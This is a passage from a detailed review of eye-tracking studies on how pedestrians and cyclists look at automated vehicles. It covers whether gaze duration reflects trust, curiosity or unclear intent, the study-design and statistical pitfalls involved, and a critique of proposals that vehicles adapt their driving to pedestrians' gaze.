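A prompt start is not always a good sign either. In a simulator study by Dommes and colleagues, the most dangerous condition had an automated car stopping in the near lane while a conventional car approached in the far one. Participants set off as early as in ordinary traffic and accepted gaps of about two seconds in the far lane, although their usual minimum was about three. Of the 103 virtual collisions in 7,200 trials, 53 happened in that far lane with the conventional car approaching at 50 km/h, and 35 of those involved older participants. The study did not use eye tracking, so it is unclear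 whether these people kept watching the car that had stopped or looked at the second car and misjudged its speed.

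## Other reasons people look at an automated vehicle

Pedestrians also look at cars that they trust, understand and can easily cross in front of, partly because a car is a large object moving towards them. An automated car may also be a novelty, display a light or a word that attracts attention, or have an empty seat where people expect a driver. Some of these can lengthen a look by a second or more, about as much as many of the differences that researchers have attributed to trust or perceived intent.

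### Watching traffic as usual

de Winter, Bazilinskyy and colleagues had 36 people walk a short route through a parking garage in eye-tracking glasses. Approaching cars received 8.8% of their looks, and the drivers of those cars another 3.2%. Parked cars received far more, at 31.7% for their backs, sides and fronts together. People have good reasons to look at a parked car, since it may pull out and they have to walk around it, but nobody would take these looks as a sign of distrust.

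Gaze duration on an automated car therefore means little unless it is compared with gaze duration on an ordinary car that moves in the same way. Lyu and colleagues made that comparison in their video experiment, where five versions of one car, with and without a driver, followed identical paths. When the car drove past at 50 km/h, the number of fixations did not differ reliably between the versions, and the average length of a fixation differed only slightly. The car passed 5.8 seconds after it appeared, and the researchers counted looks only from the third second, so the counts cover less than three seconds of its approach. Participants probably spent most of that time judging how soon it would arrive.

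Appearance made a clear difference only when the car braked and stopped, which gave people time to look at details. A long look at a stopped car is therefore more likely to be partly unrelated to crossing.

### Curiosity

Liu and colleagues could not rule out that people looked longer at their robotic wheelchair out of curiosity. Other researchers have found more direct signs of curiosity.

Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, studied 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands, some of whom met a car whose driver was hidden in a car-seat costume. Groups looked at this car for longer than people walking alone did, but they looked at a normal car for less time than lone walkers did. Groups may look less at a normal car because their members share the job of watching traffic. If safety had been their only reason to look at the seemingly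 driverless car, groups should have looked at that one for less time too. Probably somebody noticed the seemingly empty seat and pointed it out, and then everyone stared. This evidence is indirect, though, because groups may differ from lone walkers in other ways, such as how much of a hurry they are in.

Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, asked cyclists about their gaze. Each of the 37 participants cycled repeatedly past a slow car on a university campus in Delft, and in half of the encounters the driver wore a seat costume so that the car looked driverless. One cyclist said they tended to "stare at the vehicle longer when there's no driver in it" because it was a little strange. This person was slightly shocked the first time, then became curious about how the car worked. Another noticed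 the empty seat only while riding past and turned round for another look out of curiosity. Most of the cyclists felt safe, mainly because the car was slow.

An empty driver's seat makes people curious only if they notice it. When Berge and colleagues interviewed the cyclists after four rides, only 11 of the 37 mentioned that the car sometimes had no driver. Another 19 mentioned a driver but not the absence of one, and 7 did not mention a driver at all. An average gaze duration may therefore combine a few people who stared at the empty seat with many who never noticed it.

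### A label, a roof sensor and a lit-up icon

To test whether eye-catching parts make people look more, Lyu and colleagues changed one car in steps. They started with a conventional car with a driver, then removed the driver, put a text label on the hood identifying the car as automated, mounted a radar sensor on the roof, and finally added a pulsing icon to the grille. Each version kept the earlier changes. The table covers the clips in which the car yielded. Decision time runs from when the car appeared to when the participant pressed the key to cross, and participants rated clarity from 1 to 9.

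| Version of the car | Number of fixations | Average fixation | Decision time | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Among the fewest | Longest | 8.61 s | 7.47 |
| No driver | In between | Second shortest | 8.62 s | 7.22 |
| No driver, label | Among the most | Fairly long | 8.61 s | 7.10 |
| No driver, label, sensor | Among the most | Fairly long | 8.65 s | 7.37 |
| No driver, label, sensor, icon | Among the fewest | Shortest | 7.52 s | 8.73 |

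People fixated most often on the cars with the label but no icon. Decision times for the first four versions were within 0.05 seconds of each other, so the extra fixations cannot have come from people having longer to look.

The roof sensor probably had little to do with the extra fixations on the car that carried it. Those fixations were on the hood, where the label was. Fixations landed on the roof in only 8% of trials, and Lyu and colleagues left the roof out of their statistical tests.

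Lyu and colleagues suggest that the label confused people because it identified the car as automated without indicating whether it would stop. The clarity ratings support this only in part. The car with just the label got the lowest rating, but participants found the car with the sensor significantly clearer and fixated on it about as often. If confusion had caused the extra fixations, the clearer car should have drawn fewer. Text on a hood may attract looks whatever people think the car will do. The car's appearance also had only a small effect, accounting for about 1% of the variation in the number of fixations and about 3% of the variation in their average length.

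The results for the car with a driver are harder to interpret because it had among the fewest fixations but also the longest. If more fixations mean interest and longer ones mean mental effort, as Lyu and colleagues assume, people found this car uninteresting but hard to process. Gaze duration depends on both the number and the length of fixations, so the published results do not show whether people looked at this car for more or less time than at the others.

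The long fixations were mostly on the windshield, and the researchers suggest two explanations. The driver appeared in only one clip in five and wore red, so he may have stood out as unusual among the empty seats. He also sat completely still, unlike a real driver, which may have puzzled people.

The grille received more fixations with the icon on it than without, but the windshield received fewer than in any other version, and people looked at the car less overall. Counting only looks at the icon would therefore suggest that it held people's attention, while counting looks at the whole car would suggest that people needed to look less. Earlier decisions may explain part of the reduction, since people who watched until they pressed the key had about 4.5 seconds to look at the car with the icon after the third second, compared with 5.6 seconds for the other versions.

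### Time to read a display

Displays also take time to read or work out. In *A Video-Based, Eye-Tracking Study to Investigate the Effect of eHMI Modalities*, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed 62 people videos of a driverless car that slowed to a crawl and then stopped for them. While crawling, the car lit up one of six displays on its grille, windshield or roof: flashing Chinese text meaning "waiting", a walking figure, an arrow, a smiley, a flashing band of light or a sweeping light bar.

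Participants looked at the light bar for about 3 seconds, the band of light for 2.5 and the text for 1.8. They found the text, the walking figure and the arrow clearest and decided soonest with those displays. They found the light bar about as unclear as no display.

People therefore looked longer when the display was unclear, which seems to support Liu and colleagues' argument that people look longer when they do not understand a vehicle's intent. But the light may have puzzled them rather than the car. Someone can see that a car is slowing to a stop and still wonder what the moving bar on its grille means. Each participant also saw each kind of display at most three times, so they had little chance to learn what the abstract lights meant.

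Eisma, van Gent and de Winter (2023), in *Should an external human-machine interface flash or just show text?*, found that a flashing light on a car caught people's attention briefly, while text held it for longer. They expected people to respond more slowly to text, which a person has to look at directly, than to a flashing light, which is noticeable from the corner of the eye. Their 23 participants watched animated traffic and pressed the space bar when they felt it was safe to cross. In some trials, the screen was blurred except for a circle around the point where the participant was looking. People responded equally fast to text and lights, and faster to either than to a car without a display.

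The two results are compatible because the lights behaved differently. *The effect of cognitive load on the effectiveness of external Human-Machine Interfaces* (van Gent, 2022), a master's thesis that appears to cover the same experiment, describes a white light that went on and off twice. After that there was nothing left to look at, and people looked away from the stopping car sooner than they did with text or without a display. Guo and colleagues' lights kept flashing or sweeping until the end of the clip. Reading a word seems to take longer than noticing a flash, but less time than working out an unfamiliar light that stays on.

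In Eisma and colleagues' experiment, people watched the approaching car longest when it had no display. A message that takes time to read can therefore still shorten total looking time if it contains what the pedestrian wants to know. The label on the hood in Lyu and colleagues' videos lacked that information, which may be why it attracted more looks but didn't help people decide sooner.

The position of a display also affects how people look at it. In Guo and colleagues' videos, the first fixation on a display lasted 0.56 seconds when it was on the roof and 0.39 seconds when it was on the grille, but people looked at the grille display longer in total. The researchers think a glowing object on a car's roof is unusual enough to hold the eye for a moment, after which people look back at the parts that show how the car is moving. Neither clarity nor decision time depended on the position, so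 moving a display could change where and how long people look without changing what they understand.

Guo and colleagues also found that some people look for longer than others. Participants who scored high on a thrill-seeking questionnaire looked at the displays for 1.8 seconds on average, against 2.5 seconds for those who scored low. That gap is as large as the one between the text and the band of light. The researchers cite evidence that thrill-seekers trust automated vehicles more, so their shorter looks might reflect trust, but they might equally reflect a taste for risk. Experienced drivers looked for 2.5 seconds on average, and people who had never driven looked for 1.8. Confusion is an unlikely explanation for this difference, because the people who know more about cars looked for longer.

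### Looking for a driver

Pedestrians look at drivers to communicate with them as well as to get information. *Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle* (Sahaï, Labeye and colleagues, 2022) reviews an analysis of 650 video clips of real traffic in which gaze was the most prominent nonverbal signal pedestrians used to show drivers that they wanted to cross. A pedestrian who looks at a car for this reason may keep looking until the driver reacts, which won't happen if the driver's seat is empty.

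A pedestrian can also benefit from finding the driver. In *From sight to insight*, Onkhar (2025) showed 1,835 people animations online of an approaching car whose driver sometimes looked at them. The car's motion had the greatest effect on whether they felt safe to cross, but they also felt safer when the driver made eye contact. Their willingness to cross rose substantially when the eye contact began as the car braked.

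Pedestrians seem to look for eye contact with the driver late, since their gaze moves to the windshield only as a car with a driver comes closer. In *Gaze patterns in pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, Dey, Walker and colleagues (2019) recorded 26 people, who looked at the surroundings or the road ahead of the car while it was still far away. This agrees with AlAdawy and colleagues' finding that pedestrians cannot see a driver until the car is near. Berge and colleagues found much the same in cyclists, who looked at the ground in front of the car when it was more than 15 metres away and towards the windshield later.

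The car in Dey and colleagues' study always had a driver, so looks at the windshield do not prove that people were searching for one. When Lyu and colleagues' participants watched a car that was usually empty, they fixated more on the grille and hood than on the windshield. They may have learned that the car rarely had anyone in it.

The second half of Berge and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how much time people spend looking for a driver. After four ordinary rides, the researchers told the cyclists that the car sometimes drove itself and asked them to call out whether they could see a driver. In the ten seconds before passing the car, the cyclists then looked at it for 44.5% of the time, up from 27.4% on the ordinary rides, an increase of about 1.7 seconds. In the last five to ten metres, the share rose from 25.5% to 65.0%, and their gaze became more concentrated around the driver's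 seat. They also slowed down a little more.

This increase is larger than the 0.6-second difference between poor and good understanding of Liu and colleagues' automated wheelchair. The car drove the same way in both halves, so its behaviour cannot explain the change. The instructions can explain it, but the ordinary rides always came first, and learning that the car could drive itself may also have made people curious or cautious. Cyclists also have to watch the path ahead, so a pedestrian at a kerb might spend even longer on such a search.

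An empty driver's seat may make pedestrians look longer. They can stop looking for a driver once they see one, but if they see nobody, they still have to consider whether glare or a headrest is hiding the driver. This doubt is reasonable. In an experiment by Hensch and colleagues that Berge's group reviews, only 52% of participants recognised a driver who was there, presumably because of reflections on the windshield, while 79% recognised that a car had no driver.

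Nobody seems to have measured how much longer people search an empty car. Berge and colleagues' cyclists judged empty seats about as accurately as occupied ones (64 and 63 of 68 correct), but the study did not compare how long the cyclists looked at each. In Lyu and colleagues' videos, people's fixations on the windshield were longest when there was a driver, so an occupied seat can also hold people's gaze.

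Any extra searching probably becomes rarer as people learn what to expect. Sahaï and colleagues asked 462 pedestrians to imagine crossing in front of various cars and rate how often they would seek eye contact with the person at the wheel. Respondents said they would do so less often if the car was driving itself and that person was not watching the road. They knew in advance what the person was doing, but on a street a pedestrian has to look to find out. Someone who recognises a driverless taxi from across the road can skip this check, unlike a visitor who has never seen one.

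### Two five-second looks

Suppose Ines and Tomas each look for five seconds at a driverless taxi that brakes and stops for them. Ines trusts the taxi completely but has never seen one up close. Tomas has seen hundreds and still doubts that they notice people like him. A researcher would need observations other than gaze duration to tell that their trust differs.

The timing of the looks would help distinguish caution from curiosity. Tomas should look mainly while the taxi could still hit him, as it brakes and as he walks in front of it. Ines may look at any time, even after she reaches the far pavement, like the cyclist who turned round after passing the car. Tomas might also look back to check that the taxi is not turning into his street, but looking back for several seconds would suggest curiosity.

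Where Ines and Tomas look would be of limited use in telling their reasons apart. Ines would probably look longer at the empty seat than at the grille and hood, which visibly move as the taxi slows. But Tomas may look at the seat too, hoping to find a driver who has seen him. Making the taxi creep forward would not help either, because anyone standing in front of it would look.

A parked taxi would make a better test. Tomas and Ines don't need to cross in front of it, so Tomas has little reason to watch it, but Ines would probably still want to see inside. The researcher would have to compare their looks with those at an ordinary parked car, because almost a third of people's looks in de Winter and colleagues' garage study were at ordinary parked cars.

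The researcher could also have Ines and Tomas each meet the taxi twenty times and rate their trust after every encounter. Ines's looks should become shorter as the novelty wears off, while her ratings stay high. Tomas's looks should stay long for as long as his ratings stay low. If his looks became shorter as his trust rose, either trust or familiarity could be the reason, and the parked taxi would again be the better test.

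One person can also have both Ines's and Tomas's reasons for looking. The cyclist who was a little shocked by the empty seat and then curious about it may have had both within a few seconds. To separate them, a researcher would need to know when the cyclist's gaze moved from the road in front of the car to the empty seat, and to ask the cyclist soon afterwards what had happened in between.

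## How study design can create or hide a link

Some people look at traffic more than others do. This difference alone can lead a researcher to find a link between gaze duration and trust ratings that trust did not cause, or to miss one that it did, even with both measures from every encounter.

### People who look long at everything

Suppose two people, A and B, each meet the same automated car three times.

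| Encounter | A: look | A: trust | B: look | B: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 s | 4 | 3 s | 1 |
| 2 | 5 s | 5 | 2 s | 2 |
| 3 | 4 s | 6 | 1 s | 3 |

Whenever either person's trust rises by a point, they look for one second less, so the correlation within each person is −1. Across all six encounters, the correlation is about +0.54, because A looks longer than B and also trusts the car more. A researcher who pooled the encounters would conclude that people look longer at cars they trust.

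In the pooled correlation, the difference between A's and B's averages adds 13.5 to the numerator, and the changes within each person subtract 4. Both amounts add to the denominator, so the result is (13.5 − 4) ÷ (13.5 + 4) = 0.54. If the two people's average trust had differed by about 0.9 points instead of three, the pooled correlation would have been zero.

Pooling data from different people can also create a link between gaze duration and trust. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, had 33 people in China cross a public road used by commercial driverless taxis. Those who reported careless habits, such as crossing without checking the traffic, trusted automated vehicles slightly more. If such people also look less at every car, shorter looks will go with higher trust in the pooled data, even if nobody's gaze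 changes when their trust does.

One remedy is to standardise each person's data separately. A's and B's looks both become 1, 0 and −1, and standardising the ratings too brings the correlation back to −1. Standardising only the looks gives −0.48, because the ratings still contain the difference between A and B. Liu and colleagues seem to have standardised only gaze durations in their wheelchair experiment, so differences in how people used the rating scale may have weakened their correlation of −0.53. Standardising also hides the size of the effect, since a person whose looks vary by a fifth of a second counts as much as one whose looks vary by five seconds.

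A repeated-measures correlation, which Jayaraman and colleagues used, fits a line for each person. The lines have the same slope but can sit at different heights, so A's longer looks do not affect the result. A mixed model is similar:

look = person's baseline + b × trust + error

A random-intercept model treats people's baseline gaze durations as scattered around a common average and pulls each one towards it. With few encounters per person, the slope b can therefore still absorb some of the difference between people. The researcher can avoid this by entering each person's average trust and their departures from that average as separate predictors. In the example, gaze duration falls by 1 second for each point that a person's own trust rises, but people whose average trust is one point higher look for 1 second longer on average.

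The pooled correlation is still useful for testing whether people who look longer than others also trust the car more, which is a different question from whether one person's looks get shorter as she comes to trust it.

### Order, practice and familiarity

Both people in the table trusted the car more and looked at it less with each encounter. Trust could explain the shorter looks, but so could boredom, and none of these statistical methods can separate the two explanations unless the researcher accounts for the order of the encounters.

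Trust and looking both change with repetition. Chang and colleagues asked participants to cross as many times as they safely could in 20 minutes, and trust was higher afterwards. The taxis always responded safely, even when pedestrians made mistakes. Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020), in *Pedestrians’ Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle’s Intent to Stop*, tracked the eyes of 20 people who judged many simulated scenes with one driverless car, and found a learning effect over time. According to a later summary by Yue Yang's group at Leeds, both fixations and response times changed with repetition, whatever display the car had.

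In *Interpreting pedestrians' head movements when encountering automated vehicles at a virtual crossroad*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024) tracked pedestrians' head movements over repeated encounters. They had 38 people make 52 crossings in a room with a virtual street projected on its walls. Some of the cars that yielded had a pulsing cyan light. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), gives the model fitted to the number of head turns people made before starting to cross in front of a yielding car.

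In that model, people turned their heads 29% more often on their first encounter with a car without the light than on their first encounter with a car that had it. By the third encounter, the difference was only 4%. Head turns fell by about 11% per encounter without the light and by less than 1% with it. The difference between those two rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), so it is only suggestive. But if it is real, an experiment with a single encounter per person would show a benefit that mostly disappears by the third encounter.

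Head turns are a rough substitute for gaze, because people can look at a car ahead of them without turning their heads. Yang's thesis also contains an eye-tracking experiment, in which 30 people crossed in front of automated cars using augmented reality graphics, such as a virtual zebra crossing. The graphics reduced the total time people spent looking at the car and the graphics before crossing, and the reduction grew when people saw the same graphic again.

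What pedestrians learn over repeated trials does not always change how they cross. In *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020), 17 people did the whole experiment twice, and neither the distance gaps nor the crossing times differed between the two runs. The researchers did not report gaze, so participants may have looked less the second time even though they crossed in the same way.

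Researchers usually control for order effects by varying the order of conditions. Yang and colleagues randomised the crossings within two blocks, one with a zebra crossing and one without, and balanced which block came first. This avoids a weakness of Liu and colleagues' wheelchair experiment, in which the automated wheelchair always came last. Varying the order spreads the effects of practice and fatigue evenly across conditions but does not remove them. For example, a participant who has learned to expect a light may search for it on a car that has none.

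Practice trials can cause a similar problem. Yang and colleagues gave everyone eight practice crossings to get used to the equipment. People need this, because otherwise some of their early looks would be at the virtual world itself. But if the practice cars are automated and always stop, participants start the experiment already trusting the cars somewhat and less curious about them. Ordinary cars would be better for practice.

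Few laboratory participants are as familiar with automated vehicles as people who live among them. *It's just another car driving* (2025) collected the views of US residents who regularly encounter driverless cars on public roads. If the remark in the title is typical of these residents, the long looks researchers record in a first session may occur mainly in the first weeks after the cars arrive.

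### Screens, headsets and real streets

Participants who watch a car on a screen know it can't hit them, and it is hard to predict how this changes their gaze. They have less reason to monitor the car, which should shorten their looks. But their looks could also lengthen, because they are free to stare at the car's roof sensor when, on a street, they would be checking the other lane.

A study may also miss a link between trust and gaze if participants only signal a decision to cross, for example by pressing a key, and never step into the road. In Dey and colleagues' eye-tracking study, pedestrians stood still and used a handheld slider to show how willing they were to cross. Yang argues that this may reveal little about how people behave when they really cross. It also leaves out the crossing itself, which is when Jayaraman and colleagues found the clearest link between trust and looking.

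Headsets let people walk but narrow their view. Most show roughly 100 degrees of the scene, about half of what people see with unaided eyes. A pedestrian on a real kerb who faces the far pavement can still notice a car moving at the edge of her vision. In a headset she has to turn towards the car to know it is there, so she will probably look at it more often. A desktop screen has the opposite bias, because the whole scene is in front of her and she can watch the car from the corner of her eye.

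Comparisons with real crossings suggest that people walk fairly realistically in simulations. In Yang's virtual street, people crossed at an average of 1.16 metres per second, close to the 1.2 measured on real streets. They also turned their heads faster about one second before setting off, much like the "last-second check" seen at real crossings. On real streets, though, the extra head turning began about four seconds before people crossed. Yang suggests that the build-up was shorter in the simulation because the design left little time between the car's appearance and the crossing.

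These comparisons set one group's average against published figures for other people on other roads. They also concern walking speed and head turns, and a simulator could reproduce both but still distort how long people look at a car. To check this, researchers would have to record the same people's gaze in the simulator and on a real road, with the same car driven the same way. Nobody appears to have done this for automated vehicles.

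Nor does any study published up to late 2026 appear to have tracked pedestrians' eyes around driverless cars in ordinary service on public roads. The nearest are these:

- Chang and colleagues worked among commercial taxis on a public road. Their participants wore sensors, but the published results cover only questionnaires. The car that the researchers arranged to drive past repeatedly also had a safety driver in the front seat.
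- Hulse, in *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing*, observed 330 people around automated shuttle pods in a shared space in London, without eye tracking.
- Berge and colleagues did record gaze near a real car, but the people were cyclists and a hidden driver was at the wheel.
- Researchers in Chemnitz tested an automated shuttle on a university campus in July and August 2026. The first results, announced in idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), are people's ratings of the encounters.

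The Chemnitz results may explain why studies with real vehicles have produced little evidence about gaze. Participants generally found the shuttle safe and comfortable, with no significant difference between the simulated automated, manual and remotely driven modes. If nearly everyone feels safe, trust varies too little for a correlation with gaze to show up. Li and colleagues similarly note that in earlier field experiments with shuttles, critical situations were so rare at low speeds that researchers could do only basic statistics. A simulator can produce such situations as often as needed, but participants face no real danger.

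### Who takes part, and whose data count

Most participants in these experiments were young. Liu's ten were in their twenties, Jayaraman's thirty included 28 college students, and 31 of Chang's 33 were under 35. In *Towards the detection of driver–pedestrian eye contact* (Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2021), thirty people aged 19 to 31 stood at a kerb drawn in chalk on an indoor floor and looked at a parked car. Yang's 38 participants ranged in age from 22 to 58, but none were of retirement age.

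Age matters because older people look in different places when they cross. Yang cites a simulator study by Tapiro and colleagues in which older adults turned their heads less towards the far ends of the road and concentrated more on the path in front of them, perhaps to watch their footing. An older person who watches the ground will have a short gaze duration on the car, which a researcher using a rule derived from students would mistake for trust. In Dommes and colleagues' simulator, older participants had most of the collisions with conventional cars in the far lane, so this mistake could matter most for the people at greatest risk.

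Researchers can also narrow a sample by leaving out trials. Yang and colleagues analysed only crossings made before the car had passed. Cars approaching from the right yielded 456 times, and in about a fifth of those encounters the pedestrian still let the car go first. Excluding such encounters makes sense in a study of head turns before crossing, but in a study of trust it would remove many of the encounters in which people were most wary, and the remaining data would show a weaker link than the full set.

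### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To tell unclear intent from distrust, researchers would need to vary the two independently in a single experiment while keeping the car's motion identical. In the Chemnitz tests, how the shuttle braked and where it stopped both substantially changed how people experienced the encounter, so differences in motion could distort the results.

In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024), 30 people wearing headsets met an automated car that slowed either to let them cross or because of traffic ahead. This makes the car's intent ambiguous in a realistic way, but the traffic gives people something else to look at. A light on the car would avoid that problem. It could glow blue or green with equal brightness, and participants would learn beforehand what each colour meant. For half of them, blue would mean "stopping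 for you" and green would mean only that the car is driving itself, and for the other half the meanings would be swapped. Cars with the uninformative light would sometimes drive past, and the researchers would compare only the approaches in which the car stopped.

An experiment would have to vary trust between groups, because people cannot easily unlearn it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians*, nine participants rode in the automated vehicle before the experiment and ten did not, and the researchers suggest that the ride made people more confident when they crossed. But a ride also makes the vehicle more familiar. A better design would show both groups the same virtual car meeting twelve other pedestrians with its light off, so that both groups see the car equally often. The car would stop every time for one group and fail to stop four times for the other.

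Each participant would then meet the car twenty times, with the two lights in random order. Before each trial, they would look at a marker that appears at random to the left, in front or to the right, a method Yang used to control where people were looking at the start. The car would always take the same time to arrive, and a tone would allow people to cross two seconds after the car stopped, so everyone would have equal time to look. The researchers would record the share of that time people spent looking at the car, and then do the same for the crossing.

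After some trials, participants would say what they had thought the car was about to do and how much they would rely on it to stop for them. The question about reliance has to be about the specific car and crossing, because Lyu and colleagues found that people who trust self-driving technology in general become more cautious when they have to walk in front of it.

The explanations predict different results:

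| If gaze mainly reflects | Light that announces the stop, compared with the uninformative one | Car that always stopped, compared with one that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | Smaller gaze share before crossing, little change during it | No difference when the light announces the stop |
| Distrust | Little difference | Smaller gaze share, above all during crossing |
| Confusion, but only in people who do not trust the car to avoid them | Smaller gaze share, mainly in the group that saw failures | Smaller gaze share, mainly with the uninformative light |
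| Curiosity or habit | No difference | No difference |

Participants in Liu and colleagues' study gave the explanation in the third row for paying little attention to the manual wheelchair. If curiosity affects how long people look, their looks should also get shorter over the twenty encounters, in both groups and with both lights. Habit would instead make some people look longer than others throughout.

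The trials in which the light announces the stop would be the most informative about trust. In those trials, both groups should believe that the car intends to give way and differ only in whether they expect it to succeed. The answers to the first question would show whether that is true. Without the announcement, people who have seen the car fail may reasonably doubt that it intends to stop, so the groups would differ in perceived intent as well as in trust.

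Hesitation has to be studied in separate trials, because people who must wait for the tone can't choose when to go. In the separate trials, participants would set off whenever they liked. The researchers would compare the gaze shares of people who stepped back with those of people who waited equally long without stepping back. They could make the same comparison with the existing shuttle data.

Such an experiment would need far more people than most of the existing ones. Suppose gaze share varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and earned trust lowers it by five. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

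n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 5² ≈ 141 people,

or 282 people in the two groups together, more than nine times as many as Jayaraman's thirty. Measuring everyone's gaze share on an ordinary car first would help, because it shows who looks long at everything. If that baseline had a correlation of 0.7 with gaze share on the automated car, about 72 people per group would be enough.

The part of the experiment that varies trust has to stay in a simulator because researchers can't have a real car deliberately fail to stop for pedestrians. They could also run the part with the two lights on a closed site, using a real shuttle like the one in Chemnitz. If the lights changed people's gaze by a similar amount in both settings, researchers would have more reason to believe the simulator's results on trust.

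## Whether a vehicle could act on a pedestrian's gaze

Researchers can average gaze durations over hundreds of encounters, but a vehicle has only a few seconds to observe one pedestrian. Two groups have nevertheless proposed that automated vehicles respond to how long pedestrians look at them. Liu, Hirayama and colleagues (2020), in *What Timing for an Automated Vehicle*, advise that a vehicle make its intent clear after a pedestrian has looked at it for 0.5 seconds but before she has looked for 6.5 seconds. This is mostly harmless, although 6.5 seconds is far too long for a fast car. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that a car estimate a pedestrian's trust, partly from her gaze, and drive more defensively if she trusts it too little or more aggressively if she trusts it too much, which could get someone hurt.

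### Where the 6.5 seconds come from

Liu's group derived its limits from the wheelchair encounters, in which the median look at the automated wheelchair fell from 6.2 seconds at the lowest rating of understanding to 2.2 seconds at the highest. The researchers sorted the encounters into half-second bins by look duration. Random choice among the five ratings would produce one of the two lowest 40% of the time, so the group searched for the shortest looks after which more than 40% of ratings were that low. These lasted just over 6.5 seconds.

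The lower limit is the shortest look after which anyone reported not understanding much. The group applied the same method to safety ratings and got an upper limit of eight seconds. No participant reported feeling safe after a longer look.

The 40% threshold is hard to justify, because participants were not choosing at random. They gave one of the two lowest ratings in 22.5% of encounters with the automated wheelchair, so a bin with 35% of such ratings would already have been unusually bad. The threshold also depends on the number of points on the rating scale. On a seven-point scale with two points for poor understanding, the same reasoning would have given 29%.

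The bins were probably small as well. If looking times within each rating follow a bell-shaped curve, only about eight encounters would fall between 6.5 and 7 seconds. Going from three low ratings to four would raise their share from 37.5% to 50%, so a single rating could have moved the limit.

The limit probably comes from much the same encounters as the correlation of −0.53, so it does not independently confirm that correlation. The follow-up describes 13 participants, but it reports the same totals as the first paper did for ten, 198 manual and 204 automated encounters. These totals are very unlikely to match by chance, since the follow-up left out one participant and every encounter on the route where the wheelchair stayed out of the way.

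The wheelchair's top speed was one metre per second, so it covered at most 6.5 metres during a 6.5-second look. A car at 50 km/h covers about 90 metres in that time. Even the slow shuttles in Li and colleagues' virtual street would have passed a pedestrian before she could look at them for 6.5 seconds.

The limit also refers to total looking time, so a vehicle would have to add up separate looks. A pedestrian who looks at the vehicle 80% of the time reaches 6.5 seconds of looking after about eight seconds.

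Vehicles should still make their intent clear early, but they don't need to measure gaze to do so. In the group's 2025 experiment, a spoken message helped only if it came before the wheelchair had stopped. A vehicle that waited for a long look before signaling its intent would often be too late.

### What a vehicle could learn from one long look

In their first wheelchair paper, Liu and colleagues planned a model to predict from gaze duration whether a pedestrian understands the vehicle. A look of more than 4.5 seconds would be a poor basis for this prediction, since a pedestrian who looks that long is still more likely to understand the vehicle well than poorly. The table also gives figures for looks of more than 6.5 seconds. They are approximate because they were calculated as if looking times within each rating were normally distributed, with the published median as the mean and the published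 interquartile range divided by 1.35 as the standard deviation.

| Total look at the automated wheelchair | Encounters | Poor understanding | Neutral | Good understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any length | 204 | 22.5% | 21% | 56% |
| Longer than 4.5 s | about 82 | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Longer than 6.5 s | about 30 | 42% | 24% | 33% |

After a look of more than 6.5 seconds, poor understanding is more likely than good understanding, but its probability is still below 50%. A vehicle that responded only after such looks would also respond in only about 13 of the 46 encounters in which participants reported poor understanding.

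False alarms would do little harm if the vehicle only repeated or clarified its message, because the people behind about ten of the 30 alarms would just hear or read something they already understood. But a visual message could keep triggering new alarms. In Guo and colleagues' videos, people looked at an unfamiliar light bar for about three seconds, and a vehicle that treated this as confusion would respond with more light.

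### Driving to correct a pedestrian's trust

Jayaraman and colleagues worry about people who trust automated cars too much. The more participants trusted the cars, the closer they were to a car when they stepped into the road, and the longer they spent jaywalking. The researchers warn that this can lead to injury. They want aggressive driving to reduce that trust before the pedestrian starts to cross.

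The danger is that a pedestrian who does not look at a car may not know it is there. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) describes encounters between pedestrians and a vehicle in areas meant for walking. Some people were using their phones and paid no attention to the approaching vehicle. Others were arranging their belongings and did not see it, and a schoolboy crossed in front of it while looking elsewhere. By Jayaraman and colleagues' measure, all of these people would seem to trust the vehicle highly, and a vehicle acting on that measure would drive more aggressively towards them.

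The study's aggressive cars drove at 15.6 metres per second (about 56 km/h) and reacted to a pedestrian only from 10 metres away. On a real street, a car at that speed that began to brake 10 metres from the schoolboy, at the study's listed maximum of 8 metres per second squared, would still be travelling at about 33 km/h when it reached him.

Errors in the trust estimate could also reinforce themselves. On the virtual street, people looked less at aggressive cars than at defensive ones, probably because aggressive cars passed sooner. If a car drove more aggressively and its software counted the shorter looks as a sign of rising trust, the car would then drive more aggressively still. Engineers could avoid this by comparing a pedestrian's gaze only with gaze at cars driven in the same style, but even then the link between trust and looking was not significant while people waited to cross.

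A safer rule would let the car use gaze only as a reason to be more careful. The car could slow down for someone near the kerb who has not looked at it, because she may not have noticed it, and for someone who has looked for a long time, because she may be confused. If the car misjudged either of them, its passengers would lose a few seconds. The rule would not correct excessive trust, but a car can already protect people who trust it too much by being ready to stop.

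### What a vehicle's cameras can see

All of these proposals assume that a vehicle can tell where a pedestrian is looking, which is difficult at a distance. A camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has 32 pixels per degree. At 30 metres, an eye three centimetres wide spans fewer than two pixels, while a head spans about ten. A camera with a narrower view would record more detail, but the head would still be much easier to see than the pupils.

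Belkada, Bertoni and colleagues (2021), in *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?*, therefore used posture to estimate whether pedestrians were looking at the camera. Their software locates points on the body, such as the joints, and a small neural network makes the estimate from the positions of those points. To train and test the network, the researchers labelled pictures of 7,944 pedestrians, taken from vehicles and from a small robot on a university campus. Only 16% of the labels were for people looking at the camera.

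The software's average precision was 96.2% on the researchers' own pictures and 86.0% on an older collection of clips filmed from cars. A detector that ranks every person who is looking above everyone who is not would score 100%. On the older clips, the software that first locates bodies found only about 80% of the pedestrians.

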